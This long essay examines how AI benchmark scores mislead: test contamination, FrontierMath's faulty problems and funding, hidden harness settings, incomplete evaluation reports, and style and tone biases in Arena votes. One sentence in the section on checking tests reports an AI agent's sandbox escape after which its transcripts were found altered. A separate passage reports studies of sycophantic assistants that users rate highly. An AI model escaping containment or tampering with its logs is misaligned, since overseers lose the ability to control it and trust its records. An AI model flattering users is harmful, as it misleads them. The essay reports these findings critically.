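Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) generated the twins in *GSM-Symbolic* automatically, by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and producing 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In the baker problem, for example, the numbers of trays, rolls and sales would change, but the solver would still have to multiply and then subtract.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and found that most did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 from 42.0% to 30.5%. As with GSM1k, some strong models hardly changed. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. They named contamination as a possible cause, but also hypothesised more broadly that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

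Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistics were weak. A score of 87% on only 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, but their significance test treated the score on the original questions as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, used the paper as a case study in statistical rigour. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply in an appendix that the right test depends on one's assumptions, and concede that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

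Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, because 50 versions of one question aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests at the 5% level. For five of the eight, the effect was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompts.

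They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, measured by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. For example, a question about a baker who has 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50 has a total of 0.78 + 1.08 + 1.70 = 3.56, while the same question with 16 trays of 24 rolls and 150 sold has a total of 4.76. Language models make more mistakes in arithmetic with larger numbers, so harder sums may explain some of the fall. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, half of the remaining significant effects disappeared.

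The scores of the other 12 models may still have been inflated, since a re-evaluation based on 100 original questions can easily miss a fall of a few points. It also left out the closed models. But it removes most of the support for a general claim about reasoning, and it shows how easily a fall caused by harder questions in a twin test can be mistaken for evidence of memorisation. GSM1k is stronger evidence because Zhang and colleagues matched the sizes of the answers.

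The most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic* was that models' scores fell when irrelevant information was added to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Many models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's score dropped from 94.9% to 63.1% with such additions, and one smaller model's fell by more than 65%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, found almost the same drop at first. The original questions had never been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 had written new distractions for 945 problems, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. One rejected example mentioned that three of a basketball player's shots had later counted for two points instead of three, which a sensible reader might well take into account.

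On the 117 clean problems, the scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A sample this small could miss a small real effect. Another model judge accepted 36% of the distractions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, but the problems it selected gave the same result. The original drop therefore seems to reflect ambiguous questions more than memorised answers.

GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic tested models that developers replaced long ago, and their problems are now too easy to distinguish the best models. The nearest equivalent for recent programming models is the comparison in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, where two models scored 13 to 16 points lower on altered tasks. That comparison is open to the same doubt about difficulty that Długosz and colleagues raised about GSM-Symbolic.

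### Splitting one test in two

When the training data is public, researchers can divide an existing test into seen and unseen questions instead of writing a matching new one. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) did this for HumanEval and MBPP in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. They searched two open training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for programs resembling each reference solution. They kept the 500 closest passages for each solution, then compared them with it using a plagiarism detector that ignores superficial changes such as variable names.

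One study found perfect matches in the Pile for 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's. In the Stack, it found perfect matches for 18.9% of HumanEval's and 20.8% of MBPP's, even though the Stack's developers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by searching for matching text.

Removing the matched questions lowered the scores. StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on the Stack, fell from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval and from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on the Pile, fell from 9.8% to 4.2% on HumanEval.

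These drops would overstate inflation if the matched questions were easier than the rest. Riddell and colleagues checked this for MBPP by using models trained on the Pile as a control group, since the Pile lacks most of the MBPP solutions found in the Stack. Those models generally did worse on the questions StarCoderBase had seen than on the others, so the seen questions were not easier in general, and exposure is the more likely reason for StarCoderBase's advantage. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because the Pile and the Stack contain many of the same HumanEval solutions.

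The paper's largest figures are less informative. Riddell and colleagues compared the tenth of questions whose solutions most resembled the training data with the tenth that resembled it least. For the largest models, accuracy differed by 32 to 62.5 points. But a tenth of HumanEval is only 16 problems, and the solutions with the closest matches are likely to be short, common programs that a model could write without memorising them.

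Contamination matters most to a buyer if it changes which model ranks first. It didn't among the three largest models that Riddell and colleagues tested, although removing every MBPP question with a close match in the training data cut StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia from 23.8 points to 13.9. They warned that three models were too few for a general conclusion. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) later found that models ranked differently on contaminated and uncontaminated programming tests.

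### Problems with no answer to remember

A model with an inflated score may still have the ability the benchmark tests. Phi-2 scored about 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

Unsolved problems in mathematics provide stronger evidence, because there is no published answer for a model to recall. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs can be exactly one unit apart, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model refuted this. It used algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is about 10⁻³⁸. Because ε doesn't shrink as n grows, the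 conjecture is false. A model that could only repeat what it had read would have repeated the conjecture instead of refuting it. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the result to about n^1.014, and Aaronson mentions a later claim of about n^1.034. The best known upper bound at the time was still n^(4/3).

The GPT-5.5 announcement contains both kinds of evidence. Besides the asterisk about memorisation, it reports that an internal version of the model helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some kind of order must appear. The proof checker Lean verified the argument.

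These successes show that leading models can do more than recall answers, but we can infer much less from them about any particular score. Laboratories choose which results to announce, some of the models were internal versions, and a theorem about networks is weak evidence that a model can repair a bug in Django. An unknown part of GPT-5.5's 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro could still come from memory, even if the model contributed to new mathematics.

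## What is lost when the test or the model is hidden?

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to find mistakes. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, illustrates both effects. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems specially for the test, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. Epoch published 12 of the 350 problems in the first version.

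### Mistakes that outsiders couldn't find

Epoch AI originally believed that few FrontierMath problems were faulty. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of them and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. But in May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch released a second version a month later. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

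The errors made models look further from mastering the test than they were. They affected 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the test. If each error caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a perfect model would have scored about 57%, so GPT-5.5's reported score of 51.7% on those tiers may have been close to the highest possible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed similar.

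Most of the companies whose models FrontierMath ranked couldn't read its problems. Publishing them would have let anyone check for errors, though it would not have guaranteed that somebody found them. SWE-bench Verified was public, and its faulty tests still remained for a year and a half before OpenAI's audit.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

One of those companies, OpenAI, did have access to the problems. In December 2024 it announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, compared with below 2% for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor complained that the contributing mathematicians had not known this, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

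Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch can test any model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, though it could have told the contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

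Besiroglu, quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, mentioned a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. He also cited the 50 held-out problems as a safeguard, but Bruce pointed out in *Bruce's Shortform* that this set did not yet exist. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but he said in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

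None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But even a developer that keeps a promise not to train on them can use the questions and answers to choose between versions of a model, or to adjust a harness until it suits that kind of problem. OpenAI's access doesn't seem to have determined later rankings, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected test in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. That result can't show whether o3's score in 2024 was fair.

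Secrecy also made the 25% hard to interpret. Bruce noted that only some of the problems were at the frontier of mathematics, while others were closer to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Without seeing the problems, readers couldn't judge which kind o3 had solved.

### Sending a secret question to a closed model

Testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Even if the evaluator withholds the answers, the developer could save the questions and have experts solve them. The risk grows with each new model, because evaluators usually send the same questions again.

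Epoch avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, by running it on servers belonging to another company, Fireworks. But according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, requests to Fireworks failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. For a model that scores 20%, the smaller sample raises the standard error from 2.3 points to 4.

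An evaluator can't move a closed model to another host without the developer's help. It can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions, or have the developer submit the model to an isolated environment, as NIST does in its AITE programme.

### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 public benchmarks with 4 private ones and found no meaningful difference in saturation. The paper concludes that hiding test data doesn't prevent saturation once many developers use a benchmark.

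They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level any model has reached. To measure this, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of the difference, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), so it approaches 1 as the gap disappears. When they calculate the standard error, they replace the number of test items with its square root, because otherwise a few enormous benchmarks would dominate the results.

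Suppose the first model scores 90% and the fifth scores 85% on a test of 400 items. Using the square root means calculating as if the test had 20 items. The standard error is then about 10.4 points, R is 0.48 and the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 items, the standard error is 2.3 points and the index is 0.01, which counts as low. By the square-root method, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band, out of five.

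Four private benchmarks are far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The study also measured each benchmark's saturation at only one time, so it can't show directly that private tests saturate as fast as public ones.

Saturation on a valid benchmark can mean real mastery, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, so it is not evidence of a leak. FrontierMath scores rose from below 2% to nearly 90% in about a year and a half, and in that time AI models also began to prove new theorems. A held-out test is meant to stop models from scoring well by remembering the answers, but comparing saturation rates doesn't test whether it does. Zhang and colleagues' unpublished word problems are better evidence that it can, since some models scored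 up to 8 points lower on them than on GSM8K.

### Hidden settings

A score also depends on the harness, the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. In September 2026 four companies announced models with scores on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark that Epoch AI describes as having 113 original tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. The top three scores are within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks.

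Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the scores in the four announcements and found that the companies had tested their own models but taken many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or from one another. The scores therefore did not come from one controlled experiment. Marie doesn't object to reusing a published score if the conditions match, but a company may give its new model the latest harness and the highest reasoning setting, then compare it with older results that rivals obtained with less effort.

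Sometimes two companies published very different scores for the same model on a benchmark of the same name.

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Anthropic and Meta both put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench. But someone who took the Opus score from Anthropic and the Sol score from Meta would conclude that Sol was 20 points better. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark's version, harness, tools, budget or scoring, but the published information doesn't show which was responsible.

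Other experiments show that such settings can matter. Marie cites one in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points by changing how it interacted with the computer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Scores can also vary when the settings stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a model's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used.

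Evaluators can reduce this variation by averaging several runs. Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds is a different method. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, it will average about 30% over five runs but solve about 83% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). Readers need the details because the method can vary within a single report. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* uses the average on SWE-bench Verified and the any-of-five rule on an image benchmark called ZeroBench. It also discloses that Meta repaired the tests for three SWE-bench problems.

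Technical failures can affect scores too. When Epoch tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, 21 of the 290 problems failed repeatedly because of server errors, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model scored 10%, but would have scored 17% if it had solved all 21. Readers know this only because Epoch published the failures.

Some companies' agent tools adjust how much reasoning a model does in ways that an evaluator can't see or correct, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page.

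### Tests that only the developer can run

Developers sometimes publish scores on benchmarks that nobody else can use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included Expert-SWE, an internal set of programming tasks with an estimated median completion time of 20 hours for a person. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. The announcement gave no scores for Claude or Gemini, and Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* noted that this left readers with no outside values for comparison.

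OpenAI put its own benchmark, Expert-SWE, in the table at the top of the announcement. SWE-Bench Pro, a public benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5, appeared only in the text and in a later table. *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* relays a complaint by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had buried the public benchmark in favour of its own.

OpenAI had good reasons to want another test, because it had found signs of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro and later judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. Expert-SWE may measure programming ability better, and it helps OpenAI compare its own models. But outsiders can't check whether the tasks are representative, whether the grading is fair or whether related material entered the training data. They also need the number of tasks to interpret the 4.6-point improvement. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would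 be roughly 6 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 2.

A company with many internal tests can also choose which results to publish. Private testing on Arena raises the same problem. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and the company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose Expert-SWE this way, but a reader who sees only the published result can't rule it out.

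### Hidden models

Even when the test and settings are public, outsiders may know little about the model. OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-5.5 lists the training data only by broad source, such as the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers, so readers cannot use it to check whether the data included a particular test question.

A model may also be unavailable by the time someone wants to check its score. In January 2026, for example, Epoch found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, each worth about 2 points. One was a grading error, which Epoch could fix by regrading saved answers, but the other was an error in the question itself, so Epoch had to run the models again. If a developer has withdrawn a model by then, it can't be tested on the corrected question. If the developer has changed the model but kept its name, the second run tests a different model. Dated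 names such as o4-mini-2025-04-16 help, as long as the developer doesn't change the model behind them.

Sometimes a developer never releases the system that earned the score. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch wrote that o3-mini at the high setting scored 11% in Epoch's own test, while OpenAI had announced scores of 25% or more alongside lower ones. The commenter was fairly sure no public version could reach the higher scores. Epoch's notes suggest OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems.

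### What evaluation reports leave out

Angulo and colleagues (August 2026) measured how much of this information evaluation documents normally include. They collected 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. Two coders who had not helped design the study looked for eight kinds of information about the first capability score in each document. One was the elicitation budget, meaning the harness and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them. After exclusions, 38 documents remained.

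| Information about the score | Reported in full | Mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|
| Results for subgroups of items | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Whether others can regenerate the test | 11% | 50% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% |

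The percentages are less certain than they look, because the coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agree on 80% of documents but would agree on 75% by chance, kappa is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The version they used also penalizes a disagreement between "absent" and "full" more than one between "absent" and "partial". The median kappa for the eight kinds of information was 0.21. When one coder coded five documents again, agreement with the earlier codes was 0.84.

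Kappa can fall to zero even when coders rarely disagree, because chance agreement is very high when nearly every document lacks the information being coded. This explains the low kappa for derivative contamination, where the coders gave the same code to 79% of documents. On elicitation budgets the coders did often disagree. They gave the same code to only 48% of documents, partly because they had different ideas of what counted as an identified harness.

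The 13% figure represents five documents and depends on how a member of the research team settled disputed cases. A more lenient reader might have counted more documents, since 92% mentioned at least some of the information. The finding that no document addressed all five contamination routes is more reliable, because none reported fully on the derivative route.

### Checking a test without publishing it

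Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators attach a form to each score with four fields: results for subgroups, the elicitation budget, the controls on each contamination route, and whether others can regenerate the test. For each route, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An evaluator who enters "unknown" should explain whether nobody outside the developer could know, nobody checked, or somebody knows but won't say.

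Allowing "unknown" makes the form practical for closed models, because evaluators often don't know what was in the training data. It also shows which questions only the developer can answer. But Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that the form can't prevent false statements. It also has no field for faults in the grader, so even a complete form for FrontierMath could have omitted the errors in 42% of its problems.

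A trusted third party can check more than a form can. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) takes its score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, from the ARC Prize organisation, which verified the result on a "semi-private" set. This removes the developer's control over the grading, but readers still have to trust the organiser's competence and independence. Payment isn't necessarily a problem, since xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath's Tier 4 without a confidentiality agreement, and the model scored 2%. An independent evaluator can still be wrong, as FrontierMath's hidden errors show.

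Publishing a random sample of a hidden test would expose many such errors with little downside. If Epoch had picked its 12 public problems at random from a set in which 42% were faulty, the chance of picking no faulty ones would have been 0.58¹², or about 1 in 700. Experts who checked all 12 carefully would almost certainly have found an error. However, a model's score on 12 problems is too imprecise to compare with its score on the hidden ones, and the published problems may leak into training data.

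Encryption is another compromise for tests that outsiders need to inspect in full. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jacovi and colleagues whose title urges researchers to stop uploading test data in plain text. If the organiser publishes an encrypted file, a program that collects web pages gets only scrambled text, while a researcher with the key can read the questions. This prevents accidental training but not deliberate training by someone who has the key. It also doesn't protect the questions once an evaluator decrypts them and sends them to a closed model.

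Evaluators can publish the settings even when they hide the questions. Epoch publishes the FrontierMath prompt, the limit of one million tokens per problem, the code, and logs of how models handled the public problems. Its changelog records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, so readers know to check whether Epoch reran a model before comparing scores from before and after that date. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers went further and tested how much time, memory and processing power the tasks needed, then chose limits that would not affect the scores.

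An agent's logs are weaker evidence if the agent could tamper with them. Angulo and colleagues report that investigators found altered transcripts after the July 2026 sandbox escape, and recommend monitoring the test environment's boundary separately.

Some tests don't need secrecy because there is no answer to hide. Epoch AI also tests models on unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, giving each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The questions are public, and a proof checker can verify an answer without a stored solution. By late October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. Once a solution is published, it can end up in a model's training data, so Epoch compares the date of each solution with the models' reported knowledge cutoffs.

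## What does a preference vote measure?

A program can check a formal proof of a problem posed by Erdős, but it can't determine which of two wedding speeches is better. Preference leaderboards instead use people's choices, which depend on length, layout and tone as well as correctness.

### How Arena collects votes

The research organisation LMSYS ran Arena in its early years, and the site took its present name in late January 2026, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

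The two anonymous answers to a visitor's prompt appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking, and the site picks two new models after each vote. At least one model is always publicly available, while the other may be an unreleased model under a code name. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard.

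Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that limits how often a very common prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the visitor tried to identify the model, and a third removes voters whose choices look arbitrary.

Since March 2026 Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. It found that votes in these battles were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It now estimates and corrects for both biases. Arena's newer leaderboard for agents uses signs such as retries and file downloads as well as votes.

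### From votes to ratings

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor a strength ξ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena gives less weight to each battle between models that meet often, so a model doesn't gain influence just because the site showed it more. The published ratings use the scale familiar from chess, on which the same formula becomes

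P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. A 10-point lead means about 51.4%, so a model rated 1,510 would lose about 486 of every 1,000 decisive votes against one rated 1,500. Distinguishing that advantage from an even contest with 95% confidence would take roughly 4,600 decisive votes between the two.

The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every model's rating would leave them unchanged. A rating therefore can't show whether a model's answers were any good. If every model on the site gave wrong answers to medical questions, one would still come first.

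### How a less accurate model can lead

Suppose model A answers 80% of prompts correctly and model B answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. Voters can check correctness on 30% of prompts, where they always choose a correct answer over a wrong one. When they can't check, or when both answers are right or both are wrong, they choose by style, and 65% prefer B's.

| Situation | Share of prompts | A's share of the votes |
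|---|---|---|
| Voter can check, and only A is right | 9.6% | 100% |
| Voter can check, and only B is right | 3.6% | 0% |
| Voter can check, but both are right or both wrong | 16.8% | 35% |
| Voter can't check | 70% | 35% |

A wins 9.6 + 0 + 5.9 + 24.5, or about 40% of the votes. B therefore leads by 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points, although it makes twice as many errors. More votes would make this result more precise without changing it. Voters would have to check correctness on about 90% of prompts for A to draw level. Even if they checked every prompt, A would lead by only 11 points, because the two models are both right or both wrong more than half the time.

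The outcome depends on the invented percentages, so the question is how real voters compare with these.

### What sways voters

Some visitors to Arena ask mathematics questions with one right answer, so researchers can check their votes. Jung and colleagues studied 2,143 such prompts from April to July 2025, using only those on which two model judges agreed about the correctness of both answers. In 23% of cases, only one answer was right, and voters picked it 74% of the time. They made mistakes on complex formulas and on precise calculations, such as taxes and discounts.

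If voters chose at random when they couldn't tell the difference, 74% would mean that they could tell in about 48% of cases. That is higher than the 30% in the example, but B would still lead by about 49 points. Mathematics is also easier to check than most subjects. When both answers were right, voters chose a winner 56% of the time, and on prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there", they chose one 79% of the time.

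People can prefer a longer answer despite its errors. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), GPT-4 wrote 12 kinds of answer to 40 general questions, some with deliberate mistakes and some cut from about 100 words to 50. One of the seriously wrong answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The study had 377 paid crowd workers compare the answers in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judge a sample of 200 pairs.

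| Type of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Short and correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Long, with several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, with several major errors | 937 | 832 |

The crowd's ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time, while the experts' ratings imply that it would lose 69% of the time. The experts' figures are imprecise because some types of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. Even the crowd rated long correct answers highest, so its members noticed some errors but gave them too little weight.

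A confident tone makes errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowd workers missed errors overall, and missed more in the assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more confident.

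People also reward sycophancy, which means flattering users or endorsing what they already believe. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to report that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice.

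This effect seems weaker on Arena, where people ask about many things besides their own lives. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined votes from Arena and two other collections and considered whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

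*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that accuracy still contributes more to users' choices than any of these features. Most of accuracy's effect comes from users avoiding very inaccurate answers. Votes may therefore reliably separate a poor model from a good one but still be a weak guide to which of two good models makes fewer mistakes. In the paper's statistical model, 16% of users give no weight to accuracy, but that figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers.

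### Correcting the ranking for style

Arena tries to remove the influence of style by estimating it from the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, called style control, which adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The log-odds that A wins become

ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

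where each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ measures how strongly that feature attracts votes. For length, z is a normalised version of (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B). Before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

The calculation estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style together. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in length and formatting from prompt to prompt, and because many models are compared. The corrected rating estimates how well a model would do if its opponent's answers had the same length and formatting as its own.

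Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while each of the others was 0.031 or less. In an otherwise even contest, one unit of the normalised length difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

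These changes show that style and rank are connected, but not that the corrected ranking is the true one. A longer answer may win because it includes a step the shorter one omits. If so, correcting for length takes away credit the model earned. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and suggests randomised experiments. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed arena. Adjusting for formatting, length and language changed the ranking, but the study couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

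Style control can't correct for anything that nobody has measured. The original version didn't correct for tone, for example, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for how long answers take to load. Style control also doesn't help voters notice mistakes. In the invented example, a perfect correction would divide the style votes equally, and A would win 53% of all votes, a lead of about 21 points. If voters could also check every answer, A would win 60% and lead by 70.

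### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised a second-place score on Arena. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The released version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

That month the site published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which extended style control to emoji and tone. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. One answer rated very positive began, "A very specific and delightful question!" Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the correction, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

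Tone doesn't fully explain these win rates, since the cheerful models may also have been better in other ways. With all the style features included, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.0285, compared with 0.2381 for length. The coefficient for emoji was slightly negative, so emoji didn't seem to attract votes on their own.

Voters liked the experimental Maverick's answers, and their votes were counted correctly. On data released in July 2025, it still came ninth in a plain Bradley–Terry ranking that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives as an example. It was 57 points behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means it would win about 42% of decisive votes between them. The score was misleading because people read it as a score for the model they could download, and perhaps as evidence of general ability. The gap between 2nd and 32nd place doesn't measure how much more or less accurate the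 tuned version was.

Arena now requires developers who offer early access to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule addresses mismatches between the tested and released models, but developers can still tune a public model to please voters. The rule also does not address the selective reporting of private tests, a main concern in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

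### What the average hides

A single rating cannot distinguish differences in taste from chance. Suppose 60% of voters always prefer model C and 40% always prefer model D. C leads by about 70 points, the same lead it would have if every voter had a 60% chance of choosing C on each prompt. In the first case, the leaderboard recommends the wrong model to readers who share the minority's taste, who make up 40% if readers are like voters.

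Real users disagree about formatting. According to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, a user with average tastes prefers a response with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the one without, and 46% dislike emoji. Style control estimates a single effect of each feature for all voters, so it can't represent a feature that some voters like and others dislike.

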